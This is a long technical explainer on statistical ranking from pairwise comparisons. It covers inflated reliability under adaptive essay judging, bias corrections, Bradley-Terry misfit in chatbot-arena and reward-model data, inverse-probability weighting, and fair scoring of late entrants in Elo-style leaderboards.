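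Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment suspected that adaptivity was producing these figures. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations in which the SSR exceeded 0.8 even when the data were random. Random outcomes carry no information about quality, so the true reliability was zero. With 20 comparisons per item, an SSR of 0.8 requires a spread of about 1 logit, and in these simulations all of that spread must have come from chance.

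Pollitt objected that the simulations did not resemble real judging. The dispute was largely about how much the items truly differ in quality. The scheduler uses early results to choose later pairs, and those results mostly reflect quality if the differences are large, but luck if they are small. Pollitt's own simulations used a spread of quality that was meant to be realistic and came from earlier adaptive studies. That is circular if adaptivity had already inflated the spread in those studies.

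### The test on 150 essays

Bramley and his colleague Sylvia Vitello then collected real data, using 150 essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. Candidates had written a diary entry or blog of about 500 words on the theme "…and it made me change my mind", according to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*. The judges were all examiners for the same exam board. Hamilton and Tawn, who later reanalysed the data, describe three sets of comparisons.

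| Comparisons | Essays | Judges | Comparisons per essay | Reported standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 150 | 18 | 14.4 | 4.65 |
| Random | 150 | 16 | 13.3 | 1.77 |
| All-play-all | 20 | 17 | 17 | – |
| All three combined | 150 | 34 | 31.3 | 1.52 |

The adaptive scheduler began with random pairs and moved gradually towards the most informative ones. On its scale, an essay one standard deviation above the average would beat an average essay 99% of the time, compared with 82% on the combined scale.

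The researchers used the all-play-all comparisons, which covered almost every pair among 20 of the essays, to work out how far the adaptive scale had stretched. In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) first compared the reported reliability of 0.97 with estimates of 0.82 from the all-play-all comparisons and 0.70 for random pairing. The final analysis revised these estimates to 0.84 and 0.72. As another sign of trouble, Hamilton and Tawn note that the adaptive data had a higher SSR on their own than when combined with the rest, even though the combined data had more than twice as many judgements per essay.

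Even after correction, reliability was higher with adaptive pairing than with random pairing, and adaptive pairing used only about one more comparison per essay. Adaptive pairing may therefore have really improved reliability. But the scores from random pairing correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one. Different examiners judged the two sets, which could explain part of either difference. The figure of 1.77 for random pairing is also a little uncertain, because eight essays won or lost every comparison and their scores came from an unspecified extrapolation rule.

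### The developers change the algorithm

Around the time of Bramley's simulations, Digital Assess, the company behind the software, found a similar problem. It had two panels of judges rank the same International Baccalaureate essays. The SSR was 0.95, but Kimbell reports that the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. If 95% of the variance in each panel's scores had been real and shared, the correlation should have been close to 0.95. Some of the shortfall could have come from the panels valuing different things, which a single panel's SSR can't detect. Two mathematics studies with the same software found higher correlations, 0.86 and 0.87, with an SSR of around 0.9.

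Rangel-Smith and Lynch (2018) looked for a fix by simulating 100 items over 40 rounds, with 40 runs for each combination of true spread and minimum gap between paired items. The SSR was too high in the first ten rounds under every setting. Adaptive pairing inflated it most when judges could barely tell the items apart. With widely spread items, however, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability ten rounds earlier than random pairing.

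They recommended a gap of 1.5 to 2.5 logits instead of 0.67. They also advised users not to trust the SSR before round 15 with a gap of 1.5, or before round 12 with a gap of 2.5.

Kimbell asked Bramley in 2020 whether this answered his criticism. By Kimbell's account, Bramley thought a true standard deviation of 1.9 was realistic and a gap of 1.5 sensible, and agreed that 15 rounds would then remove the inflation. An SSR above 0.9 would take about 20 rounds. But Bramley asked whether adaptivity was still worthwhile, since random pairing gives a secure result with some extra judging. Kimbell, who worked on e-scape, answers that adaptivity is a matter of degree and that a good algorithm can keep much of the efficiency while controlling the bias.

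A rough calculation supports Bramley's doubt. A comparison yields 90% of the maximum information at a gap of 0.67 logits, 60% at 1.5 and 28% at 2.5. If true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.9, randomly drawn pairs average about 50%. A gap of 1.5 is therefore only modestly better than random pairing, and a gap of 2.5 is worse. These figures probably understate the benefit of adaptive pairing somewhat, because the scheduler uses estimated gaps, which tend to be larger than the true ones.

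RM Education, which now owns the software, has adopted the recommendations. RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* tells users that they can be confident in the results. Kimbell supports the new settings with simulation and Bramley's agreement, but he reports no repeat of the essay test with the revised algorithm. No More Marking instead stopped work on its own adaptive scheduler, according to Hamilton and Tawn.

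### Four penalties under Swiss pairing

Hamilton and Tawn think this reluctance wastes judges' time, and they tried to correct the estimates instead of changing the schedule. They simulated exercises with 100 items and 20 rounds, with every item appearing once per round. The true scores had a standard deviation of 2 and followed a normal, a two-humped or a skewed distribution. For each distribution, they ran 1,000 exercises with random pairing and 1,000 with Swiss pairing, and fitted each exercise with four different penalties.

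Each penalty adds a small amount $a_r$ to item $r$'s win total before the fit, negative for strong items and positive for weak ones.

| Penalty | Adjustment $a_r$ | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Win share | $0.3\,(1 - 2w_r/m_r)$ | The share of its comparisons that the item won |
| Average win probability | $0.3\,(1 - 2\bar p_r)$ | The item's fitted chance of beating each other item, averaged over the whole pool |
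| Dummy item | $0.25\,(1 - 2p_{r0})$ | The item's fitted chance of beating an imaginary average item |
| Firth's method | $\tfrac12 \sum_j h_{rj}(1 - 2p_{rj})$ | The item's fitted chances against its actual opponents, weighted by each pair's influence on the fit, $h_{rj}$ |

The win-share penalty is the common default in education. Firth's method, which David Firth proposed in 1993, is a general technique that cancels the largest term in the bias of a maximum likelihood estimate.

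With random pairing, all four penalties kept the bias small. With Swiss pairing, estimates were too high for strong items and too low for weak items under every penalty. The penalty based on average win probability had clearly lower bias and error than the other three, and it was the only one that gave roughly the right standard deviation.

The win-share penalty fails because Swiss pairing moves win rates towards one half. Consider an item 4 logits above the average, which has about a 93% chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. Under random pairing it wins about 18.6 of its 20 comparisons, and the win-share and average-probability penalties both deduct 0.26 wins. Under Swiss pairing it might win only 12, and the win-share penalty then deducts 0.06, as if the item were close to average. The average-probability penalty still deducts about 0.26, because it is based on all 99 rivals, including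 those the item was never compared with.

An adjustment of a quarter of a win barely changes one item's score directly. But every strong item receives a similar deduction, and each item's score depends on its opponents' scores, so the small adjustments add up from the middle of the scale to its ends.

Firth's method has a different problem because its standard formula treats the schedule as fixed. The correct formula would average over all the schedules that could have arisen, and in general nobody knows how to compute that average.

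The advantage over the dummy item is harder to explain. Hamilton and Tawn show that the average-probability penalty multiplies the likelihood by a power of $p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})$ for every pair in the pool, so it favours scores that place items close together. They also calculated how often each pair met in the Swiss simulations, and the pattern closely resembled this penalty and was less like the dummy item's. The idea is that when a scheduler matches similar items, a meeting between two items suggests that they are similar.

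This argument is heuristic, since it rests on the resemblance between plots and the schedule drops out of the exact likelihood. Hamilton and Tawn didn't tune each penalty for Swiss pairing, so part of the advantage could come from the penalty's strength rather than its form.

### The essay data again

The same penalties gave very different results on the adaptive essay data. The table shows the standard deviations that Hamilton and Tawn obtained.

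| Penalty | Adaptive | Random | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | – | 1.52 |
| Firth's method | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Win share (0.3) | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Dummy item (0.25) | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Average win probability (0.3) | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Average win probability (0.5) | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

With all the data, the choice of penalty makes little difference, and the standard deviation lies between 1.24 and 1.52. With the adaptive data alone, the standard deviation ranges from 1.43 to 4.60. The default penalty removes less than a third of the excess standard deviation. The average-probability penalty removes most of the excess at a strength of 0.3 and all of it at 0.5.

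Hamilton and Tawn also used the 20 all-play-all essays as a check. Examiners had judged each one about 45 times across the three sets, so the essays' combined scores were probably close to the truth. The average-probability penalty brought the adaptive scores much closer to those combined scores than the other penalties did.

Choosing the strength still requires judgement. A value of 0.3 was enough for Swiss pairing, but the essay scheduler matched items more closely and seemed to need 0.5. On the random data, 0.5 shrank the scores too much. An analyst with only the adaptive data would have had no combined scale to compare against, and the choice between 0.3 and 0.5 changes the standard deviation by a quarter.

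### Correcting the bias by simulation

Hamilton and Tawn's preferred remedy is a bootstrap, which estimates an error by simulating the data collection many times.

1. Fit scores to the real judgements.
2. Treat those scores as true and simulate a new exercise. For Swiss pairing, keep the real first-round pairs and let the scheduler choose later pairs from the simulated results.
3. Fit scores to the simulated judgements.
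4. Repeat the simulation 40 times and average each item's simulated scores.
5. Subtract the average excess over the original score from that original score.

For example, if an essay has a fitted score of 3.0 and its simulated scores average 3.6, the estimated bias is 0.6 and the corrected score is 2.4. The method captures the effect of adaptivity because the scheduler responds to chance results in the simulations just as it did in the real exercise.

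In tests on 100 simulated exercises for each combination of distribution and scheduler, the correction brought the bias close to zero in every case, whichever penalty was used for the first fit. It also substantially reduced the typical error under Swiss pairing, but under random pairing it added little to the effect of a penalty alone. The simulated exercises also provide confidence intervals, which are useful when there are too few judgements for the standard formulas.

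To use the bootstrap correction, the analyst needs the exact scheduling algorithm. Hamilton and Tawn didn't have it for the essay study, so they could not try the bootstrap on those data. In their tests, they generated every judgement from the Bradley-Terry model. If real judges disagree about quality, the bootstrap's simulated exercises will lack that disagreement, and the correction may be less accurate. When the scheduler is unknown, Hamilton and Tawn tentatively recommend the average-probability penalty at 0.5.

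### How many comparisons are enough?

Even without adaptive pairing, the SSR can mislead when data is sparse. Crompvoets and colleagues simulated random pairing with 20 to 100 items and compared the SSR with the true reliability, which they define as the squared correlation between true and fitted scores. They recommend at least 41 comparisons per item. The average number needed to estimate the variance of the scores accurately ranged from 24 to 119, depending on the number of items and their true spread.

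The figure of 41 is deliberately cautious. It comes from the most demanding case, 20 items that differ little in quality, and is meant to ensure that in 95% of exercises the SSR is no more than 0.10 below the true reliability. The scores may be good enough sooner, but it would not be safe to judge that from the SSR.

Kinnear and colleagues arrived at a lower requirement by reanalysing real data from 101 judging sessions in 41 papers. They concluded that 20 comparisons per item are generally enough for an SSR of 0.8. (They express this as a total of ten comparisons for every item, but each comparison involves two items, so each item appears in 20 on average.) The essay study and the geography trial both used fewer than 20 comparisons per item.

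### Damage to the scale and damage to the order

Multiplying every score by three changes no item's rank. It also leaves the squared correlation with the true scores unchanged, so the true reliability stays the same while the SSR rises. The average bias in Hamilton and Tawn's Swiss simulations would also leave the items in the right order. Ranks go wrong when chance errors in individual scores change the order of the items, and anyone relying on the SSR can miss this.

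A more direct check is split-half reliability. An analyst randomly divides the judges into two groups, fits separate scores for each group and correlates them, then repeats this many times and takes the median correlation. Stretching both sets of scores doesn't raise the correlation. Across all 101 sessions, Kinnear and colleagues found a median split-half reliability of 0.79, compared with 0.91 for the SSR. Split-half reliability exceeded 0.7 in 68 sessions, while the SSR exceeded it in 96.

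That gap overstates the problem, because each half has only half the data. The standard Spearman-Brown formula adjusts for this by turning a split-half value of $\rho$ into $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, which raises 0.79 to 0.88. In the 64 sessions known to be non-adaptive, the two measures correlated at 0.86. Kinnear and colleagues conclude that the SSR is an adequate substitute in such sessions if researchers require an SSR of at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

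That analysis excluded adaptive sessions because of the inflation. Among sessions with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, the average SSR was 0.92 for the 19 adaptive sessions and 0.85 for the 32 non-adaptive ones. This difference fits the experimental evidence, but the sessions also differed in their items and judges.

Split-half correlations may also overstate reliability in adaptive sessions. The scheduler uses results from all the judges, so an item that wins by luck with one group will be paired with stronger-looking opponents when the other group judges it, which can raise its score there too. Using two panels with separate schedules, as in the International Baccalaureate test, avoids this. The correlation of 0.64 in that test is the clearest sign that an adaptive ranking can be much less repeatable than its SSR implies, although the mathematics results show that this doesn't always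 happen.

A stretched scale may do little harm to a school that only wants to rank its essays. It matters more when someone uses the distances between scores, for example to predict how often one item will beat another. If an exercise stops once the SSR reaches a target, an inflated SSR ends the judging too early, which makes the ranking less accurate too.

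## What if preferences do not fit the model and some pairs are compared more than others?

More data can remove the bias from adaptive pairing, but not the distortion that arises when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Every fit is then a compromise between the pairs, and it gives more weight to those that people compared most often.

### What the fit minimises

Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the true probability that item $i$ beats item $j$, and let $q_{ij}$ be the share of all comparisons that are between those two items, whoever wins. The shares $q_{ij}$ make up the comparison distribution. With unlimited data, the average Bradley-Terry loss per comparison is

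$$\sum_{i<j} q_{ij}\,\big[-\pi_{ij}\log p_{ij} - (1-\pi_{ij})\log(1-p_{ij})\big]$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the scores imply. Each bracket splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{i<j} q_{ij}\,H(\pi_{ij})}_{\text{does not involve the scores}} \;+\; \sum_{i<j} q_{ij}\,\Big[\pi_{ij}\log\frac{\pi_{ij}}{p_{ij}} + (1-\pi_{ij})\log\frac{1-\pi_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}\Big]$$

The first part contains the entropy $H$, which measures how unpredictable the judgments are and does not depend on the scores. The second bracket is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and fitted probabilities, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. So the fit minimises the divergence from the true preferences, averaged over the comparison distribution. Pukdee and colleagues prove this in a general form that also covers reward models, where every comparison comes with a prompt.

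If the Bradley-Terry model holds, some set of scores makes every divergence zero at once. Those scores minimise the average whatever the shares are, as long as the comparisons link all the items, so the schedule affects only how precise the estimates are. If the model fails, matching one pair better means matching another worse, and the shares determine which pairs the scores match more closely.

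Pukdee and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they altered some preferences so that they no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model, while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry scores the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical distance between the learned scores and those closest scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. With the original preferences, which fit the model, this error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points.

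### A cycle of three items

The effect is easiest to see when there is no true ranking. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. If people compare the three pairs equally often, every item wins half of its comparisons and all three scores are 0.

Now suppose people compare A with B three times as often as either of the other pairs. By symmetry C stays at 0 and the other two scores are $x$ and $-x$. A's score equation sets its actual wins equal to its predicted wins:

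$$3(0.8) + 0.2 = 3\,\sigma(2x) + \sigma(x)$$

The solution is $x \approx 0.36$. The table shows what happens when each pair in turn gets the extra comparisons.

| Pair compared three times as often | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | All tied |
| A and B | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0 | A, C, B |
| B and C | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 | B, A, C |
| C and A | −0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | C, B, A |

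The preferences are the same in every row, and only the schedule determines which item ranks first. With a million comparisons, the standard errors would be a few thousandths of a logit, so the ranking would look certain.

The ranking A, C, B summarizes the preferences poorly. It contradicts two of the three majority preferences, since C usually beats A and B usually beats C. The order A, B, C would contradict only one. But with the extra comparisons of A and B, the average divergence is lower for the fitted scores (0.151) than for equal scores (0.193). If each pair counted equally, it would be higher for the fitted scores (0.224) than for equal scores (0.193).

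### How badly real preferences break the model

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight collections of results, including chess, Go, tennis and votes from Chatbot Arena. For most collections, they fitted scores to half of the results and checked whether adding those scores improved a Bradley-Terry fit to the other half. If the model held, any improvement would be due to chance. The tests rejected the model in all eight collections. Some of the misfit in the games may come from players improving or declining, which fixed scores cannot describe.

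With enough data, a test can reject a model whose errors are too small to matter. Tang and colleagues found that simple Elo ratings often predicted the next result better than methods that allow cycles. In tennis, with about 50 matches per player, Elo had an average log loss of 0.624, compared with 0.682 for a method that tracks each pair's win rate separately. (Guessing 50% every time gives 0.693.) Tracking pairs separately did slightly better on the card game Hearthstone, where the data cover only 27 types of deck with over 4,600 games each. When data are sparse, a wrong model can be the best predictor because flexible methods have far more parameters to estimate.

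In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how large the misfit is for language models and where it occurs. They started from Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. In paired comparisons, this corresponds to a product rule. If the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, they should be 6 to 1 for A over C.

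The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that the axiom fails for near-copies. Most listeners may agree on which of two recordings of the same piece of music is better, because the recordings differ in a few details, while the choice between either recording and something quite different depends on taste. A model that gives each item a single score cannot describe both situations.

Language models come in families of near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues took 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024, and gave each type of pair a multiplier $k$:

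$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = k\,(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)$$

Unrelated models have $k = 1$. A value above 1 means votes are more one-sided than the score gap implies. The researchers labelled the family relationships before looking at any votes and repeated the analysis on a smaller set of votes from 2025.

| Relationship | Multiplier, 2023–24 | 95% interval | Multiplier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
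| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% win rate into 57%, and 70% into 76%. For example, the larger version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models that both had faced implied 60.3%.

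The figure of 1.37 excludes ties, which are more common between relatives. Including them lowers it to 1.21 and hardly changes the other two multipliers. The 2025 multipliers differ from 1 when tested together, but each is uncertain by itself.

The leaderboard order barely changed when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for these relationships. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.9999, and no model moved by more than 8 Elo points. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so the misfitting pairs had little weight in the fit. That share depends on which models the arena pairs, and an arena that mostly compared new versions with old ones would give the misfitting pairs much more influence.

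The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 votes directly comparing the two versions were enough to estimate this win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many were collected.

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes test the product rule rather than the full axiom. To test the axiom, the researchers had four AI judges make 138,400 choices among two or three answers. Replacing an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of one of the others raised the log-odds of the remaining answer over the copied one by 0.10, because the near-copy took more votes from the answer it copied than from the other. Within individual prompts, the average shift was only 0.03 and could have been zero. Part of the effect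 may therefore come from related models doing well on the same prompts, rather than from how judges react to similar answers.

Some competitions depart much further from a single scale. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) replaces the gap between two scores with a separate log-odds for each pair. The log-odds can be learned from sparse data under the assumption that a few underlying patterns explain most of the table. In professional matches of the strategy game StarCraft II, the paper's best-predicting model implies that over 70% of triples of players break transitivity. This happens, for example, when a third player does better against Y than against X, yet Y usually beats X. The method can predict matches between such players, but it gives no overall ranking, only each player's average strength within a group that the analyst chooses.

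### Weighting by inverse probability

If the schedule gives some pairs too much influence, the analyst can reduce their weight. Inverse-probability weighting does this by dividing each observation's weight by the probability that the scheduler chose its pair.

Suppose that in round $t$ the scheduler chooses the pair $i$ and $j$ with probability $e_t(ij)$, which may depend on all earlier results. Let $Y_t$ be 1 if $i$ wins and 0 if it loses. After $T$ rounds, the weighted win rate is

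$$\hat\pi_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{the scheduler chose } ij \text{ in round } t\}}{e_t(ij)}\; Y_t$$

Given the history before round $t$, the scheduler chooses this pair with probability $e_t(ij)$, and $i$ then wins with probability $\pi_{ij}$. The expected value of the term is therefore $e_t(ij) \times \pi_{ij} / e_t(ij) = \pi_{ij}$. This holds in every round, whatever the history, so the average is unbiased. An ordinary win rate instead divides by the number of times the pair met, which is itself random.

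Suppose again that a favourite beats its rival 70% of the time. The scheduler always compares them once, then compares them again with probability 0.2 if the favourite wins and 0.8 if it loses.

| Results for the favourite | Probability | Ordinary win rate | Weighted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, no repeat | 0.560 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Win, win | 0.098 | 1 | 3 |
| Win, loss | 0.042 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss, no repeat | 0.060 | 0 | 0 |
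| Loss, win | 0.168 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Loss, loss | 0.072 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary win rate averages 0.763, and the weighted one averages exactly 0.7. But the weighted estimate is 3 in about one run in ten, even though a win rate cannot exceed 1. An analyst can keep it between 0 and 1 by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $T$. This introduces a small bias that shrinks with more data.

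The analyst can use the same weights to fit a Bradley-Terry model to a chosen target comparison distribution $q^*$, multiplying each comparison's log-likelihood by $q^*_{ij}/e_t(ij)$. On average, the weighted fit then minimises the divergence over $q^*$, however the scheduler chose the pairs. In the three-item cycle, comparing A with B three times as often as each other pair means choosing A and B with probability 0.6 and each other pair with probability 0.2. If the target gives every pair equal weight, each comparison of A with B counts a third as much as any other comparison, and all three scores return to 0.

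The method needs a scheduler that draws pairs at random with known probabilities and has no information about the coming result beyond past results. Every pair in the target must also have some chance of being selected. Swiss pairing fails this last condition because two essays with very different records may have no chance of being compared, and weighting cannot correct for this afterwards.

Small selection probabilities make a weighted win rate noisy, even when they are above zero. Its variance grows in proportion to $1/e_t(ij)$, since a rarely chosen pair contributes a few results with very large weights. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of comparisons as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. By this rule, 1,000 comparisons on the 3:1:1 schedule are equivalent to about 770 evenly spread ones. If the scheduler assigns 98% of comparisons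 to one pair and 1% to each of the others, the same 1,000 are equivalent to about 45.

In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the weights in simulated contests between ten language models. Each contest had 10,000 comparisons, with a reward model replacing human voters. One scheduler chose a random pair 10% of the time and otherwise chose a pair from the five current leaders. The researchers calculated 90% confidence intervals for the score gaps between all 45 pairs. They treated the gaps from a fit that weights every pair equally as the true gaps. Without weighting, the interval for the worst-covered pair contained the true gap only 40% of the time. With weighting, this rose to 88%. Under a rule that spread comparisons almost evenly, it was 88% with or without weighting.

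Adaptive selection can still help when estimates are weighted. In another test, Sargent and colleagues used weighted estimates throughout and counted how often 10,000 comparisons were enough to establish which model was best. They were enough in 38% of trials with random pairing and in 52% with a scheduler that concentrated on the undecided candidates.

They also recovered some of the lost precision by having an AI judge predict the outcomes of comparisons that no human had made, then using the weighted human votes to correct the judge's errors. This cut the mean squared error of the scores by 36% in the simulated contests. When the judge was used alone, none of the intervals for the worst pair contained the true gap. The researchers also prove that, if human preferences are noisy, the scheduler must keep sampling a pair to estimate its win rate at the usual speed, even with help from an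 AI judge.

### Ranking by average win rate

Weighting makes the fit independent of the schedule, but it still produces Bradley-Terry scores for preferences that do not follow the model. Another option is to give up the model and rank items, as Heckel and colleagues do, by their chance of beating a random opponent:

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \pi_{ij}$$

Voting theorists call this the Borda score. It ranks items in the same order as their true scores when the Bradley-Terry model holds, and it is still defined when the preferences contain cycles. Heckel and colleagues prove that if no item is almost certain to beat another, assuming a parametric model instead can reduce the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor.

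The two approaches agree when the schedule is even. Tang and colleagues prove that if every pair is equally likely to be compared, a Bradley-Terry fit to unlimited data ranks the items by average win rate, even when the model is wrong. When some pairs are compared more than others, the fit can get the order wrong even if the preferences contain a clear ranking, as in this example.

| Chance that the row item beats the column item | A | B | C | D | Average |
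|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.45 | – | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | – | 0.20 |

Suppose A usually beats B and does better than B against both C and D, but people compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D. The fit matches all three win rates exactly by putting A 0.6 logits above D and B 2.2 logits above D, so B leads A by 1.6 logits.

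Counting wins would not help, since A wins 60% of its comparisons on this schedule and B wins 90%. An observed win rate estimates the Borda score only if the opponents are a random sample of the pool, as in the algorithm of Heckel and colleagues, or if the analyst reweights the results to correct for uneven sampling.

*Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2021) compared Borda scores with a Bradley-Terry fit in simulations of 100 players whose results followed the Bradley-Terry model. Borda scores worked well when players were paired at random but failed badly when players tended to meet others of similar ability. The Bradley-Terry fit handled both kinds of pairing.

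The choice changes their ranking of 86 statistics and economics journals, which treats a citation as a win for the journal cited. The *American Economic Review* ranks first by Borda score and sixth by the Bradley-Terry fit. The *Annals of Probability* ranks 13th by Borda score and third by the fit, because other journals rarely cite it but it almost never cites them.

So neither method is safer in general. A Bradley-Terry fit can handle an uneven schedule if the model is roughly right, while average win rates can handle any preferences if opponents are chosen at random.

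### Near-copies and the choice of target

Even when every pair gets equal weight, the result depends on which items are in the pool. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of C to the three-item cycle, and people compare all six pairs equally often. B usually beats both C and the copy, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. A usually loses to both and wins 40%. C and its copy win 50% each. The Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.31 for B, −0.31 for A and 0 for both copies of C. B has moved from a three-way tie to first place, although nobody's preferences have changed. Adding the copy has the same effect on A and B as doubling the number of their comparisons with C.

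Preference data is likely to contain near-copies because language models often write similar answers to the same prompt. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a method robust to near-copies if the change in learned rewards from adding a copy of an existing answer shrinks to zero as the copy gets closer to the original. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit with a penalty on large rewards is not robust in this sense.

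Their alternative weights each answer by how distinctive it is. They represent answers as points in a space, and an answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. Two near-copies split roughly the share that one would have had alone. In the cycle, C and its copy would each get half of C's original weight, and the tie would return. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust if similar answers are worth similar amounts to each annotator.

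The researchers illustrated the problem with answers to the request "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. On the original data, reward models trained in the standard way gave romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-copies, art received the highest. With the new weights, adding near-copies hardly changed the rewards. The researchers built this example to show the effect, so it isn't evidence of how often near-copies distort real reward models. Their proofs also assume that every pair is compared many times, but in most real preference data each answer is compared only once.

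Someone still has to choose the target, because no statistical method can determine which pairs should matter. A company choosing between the two best models might give most weight to comparisons among the leaders. A public leaderboard might weight every model equally, or weight every family of models equally so that a lab gains nothing by entering ten variants. These targets would all give the same scores if the Bradley-Terry model held, but they can produce different winners when it fails, so a published ranking is hard to interpret unless the target is published with it.

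Even the weights for near-copies involve such a choice, because they depend on how the analyst measures similarity. Two descriptions of Paris that both dwell on romance are near-copies if the analyst compares topics, but may be very different if the analyst compares wording.

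## Are items that enter late scored fairly?

Items enter late when a leaderboard adds new language models or a school places this year's essays on last year's scale. Whether these newcomers get fair scores depends largely on the method. Elo can underrate a strong newcomer for dozens of comparisons, because every rating starts at an arbitrary value. If analysts instead fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the data together, the date of entry makes no difference as long as the model holds and preferences are stable. But newcomers tend to have few comparisons, a narrow range of opponents and weak links to older items. The judges or tasks may also have changed since the older items were scored.

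### How long a starting value lasts

Suppose a newcomer is truly 200 Elo points better than its opponents, whose ratings stay fixed at 1000. It wins 76% of its games on average. If it also starts at 1000, the Elo formula predicts only 50%, so with a step size of 32 it gains 32 × (0.76 − 0.50), or about 8.3 points, from its first game on average. The gains shrink as the rating rises. Repeating the average update gives these figures:

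| Games played | Average rating | Points below the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 | 200 |
| 1 | 1008 | 192 |
| 10 | 1068 | 132 |
| 20 | 1111 | 89 |
| 50 | 1171 | 29 |
| 100 | 1195 | 5 |

Szczecinski shows that the time to converge is inversely proportional to the step size, while the variance after convergence is proportional to it. In the example, doubling the step to 64 cuts the shortfall after 20 games to about 40 points but raises the standard deviation of the settled rating from about 53 points to 76.

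A common compromise is to start with a large step and shrink it. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes an arena for AI agents that operate computers, in which the step falls from 48 towards 12 as an agent plays more games. With those settings, the newcomer in the example would still be a little over 70 points short after 20 games.

The starting value can also go out of date. *An Elo-based rating system for TopCoder SRM* (2019) covers a programming contest that gave every new player a rating of 1200. Existing players improved and newcomers arrived better prepared, so the paper raises the entry rating by a fixed amount each year.

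Late entry can also affect the older items' scores. In ordinary Elo, whatever the newcomer gains, its opponents lose. If it joins nine players who are all correctly rated at 1000, the ratings eventually settle around 1180 for the newcomer and 980 for everyone else. The 200-point gap is correct, but the nine have each lost 20 points even though they play as well as before. Kovuru and Jannu avoid this in their published ratings by setting the zero point from established agents only. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves that adding one model to a Bradley-Terry fit can only slightly change the other models' scores when every pair has the same number of votes and the total is large.

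### What a refit repairs

A joint fit has no starting value and ignores the dates of the comparisons. If the newcomer wins 15 of its first 20 games, the refit immediately puts it at 1191. That estimate has a standard error of about 90 points, as large as Elo's average shortfall, but it is about as likely to be too high as too low.

Penalties pull items with few comparisons towards the middle. With the win-share penalty, a newcomer with 15 wins out of 20 gets 1184, while one with 3 wins out of 4 gets 1158, though both won 75% of their games against the same opposition. The same pull raises a weak newcomer's score.

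The penalty almost entirely determines an unbeaten newcomer's score, so Kovuru and Jannu withhold an agent's fitted rating until it has played 30 rated games. Even then, the rating's standard error is at least 63 points if the opponents' ratings are known exactly, and larger if they are not.

Drawing a newcomer's opponents from one part of the scale does no harm if the scoring model holds, but if it fails, the score may describe only how the newcomer does against those opponents. In the Arena votes that Bakshi and colleagues analysed, the log-odds between versions of the same model were 1.37 times what their scores implied. Suppose a lab's new version should score half a logit above the old one, but people compare it only with the old one. Its score will then be about 0.69 logits above the old one's, which is 32 Elo points too high.

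Average win rates are even more sensitive to the choice of opponents. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) describes a leaderboard of forecasting models that gives each opponent equal weight and leaves out missing pairs. A model stays provisional until it has three eligible opponents and a chain of comparisons connecting it to the main group. A newcomer that meets both conditions would still get an inflated average if its three opponents happened to be weak.

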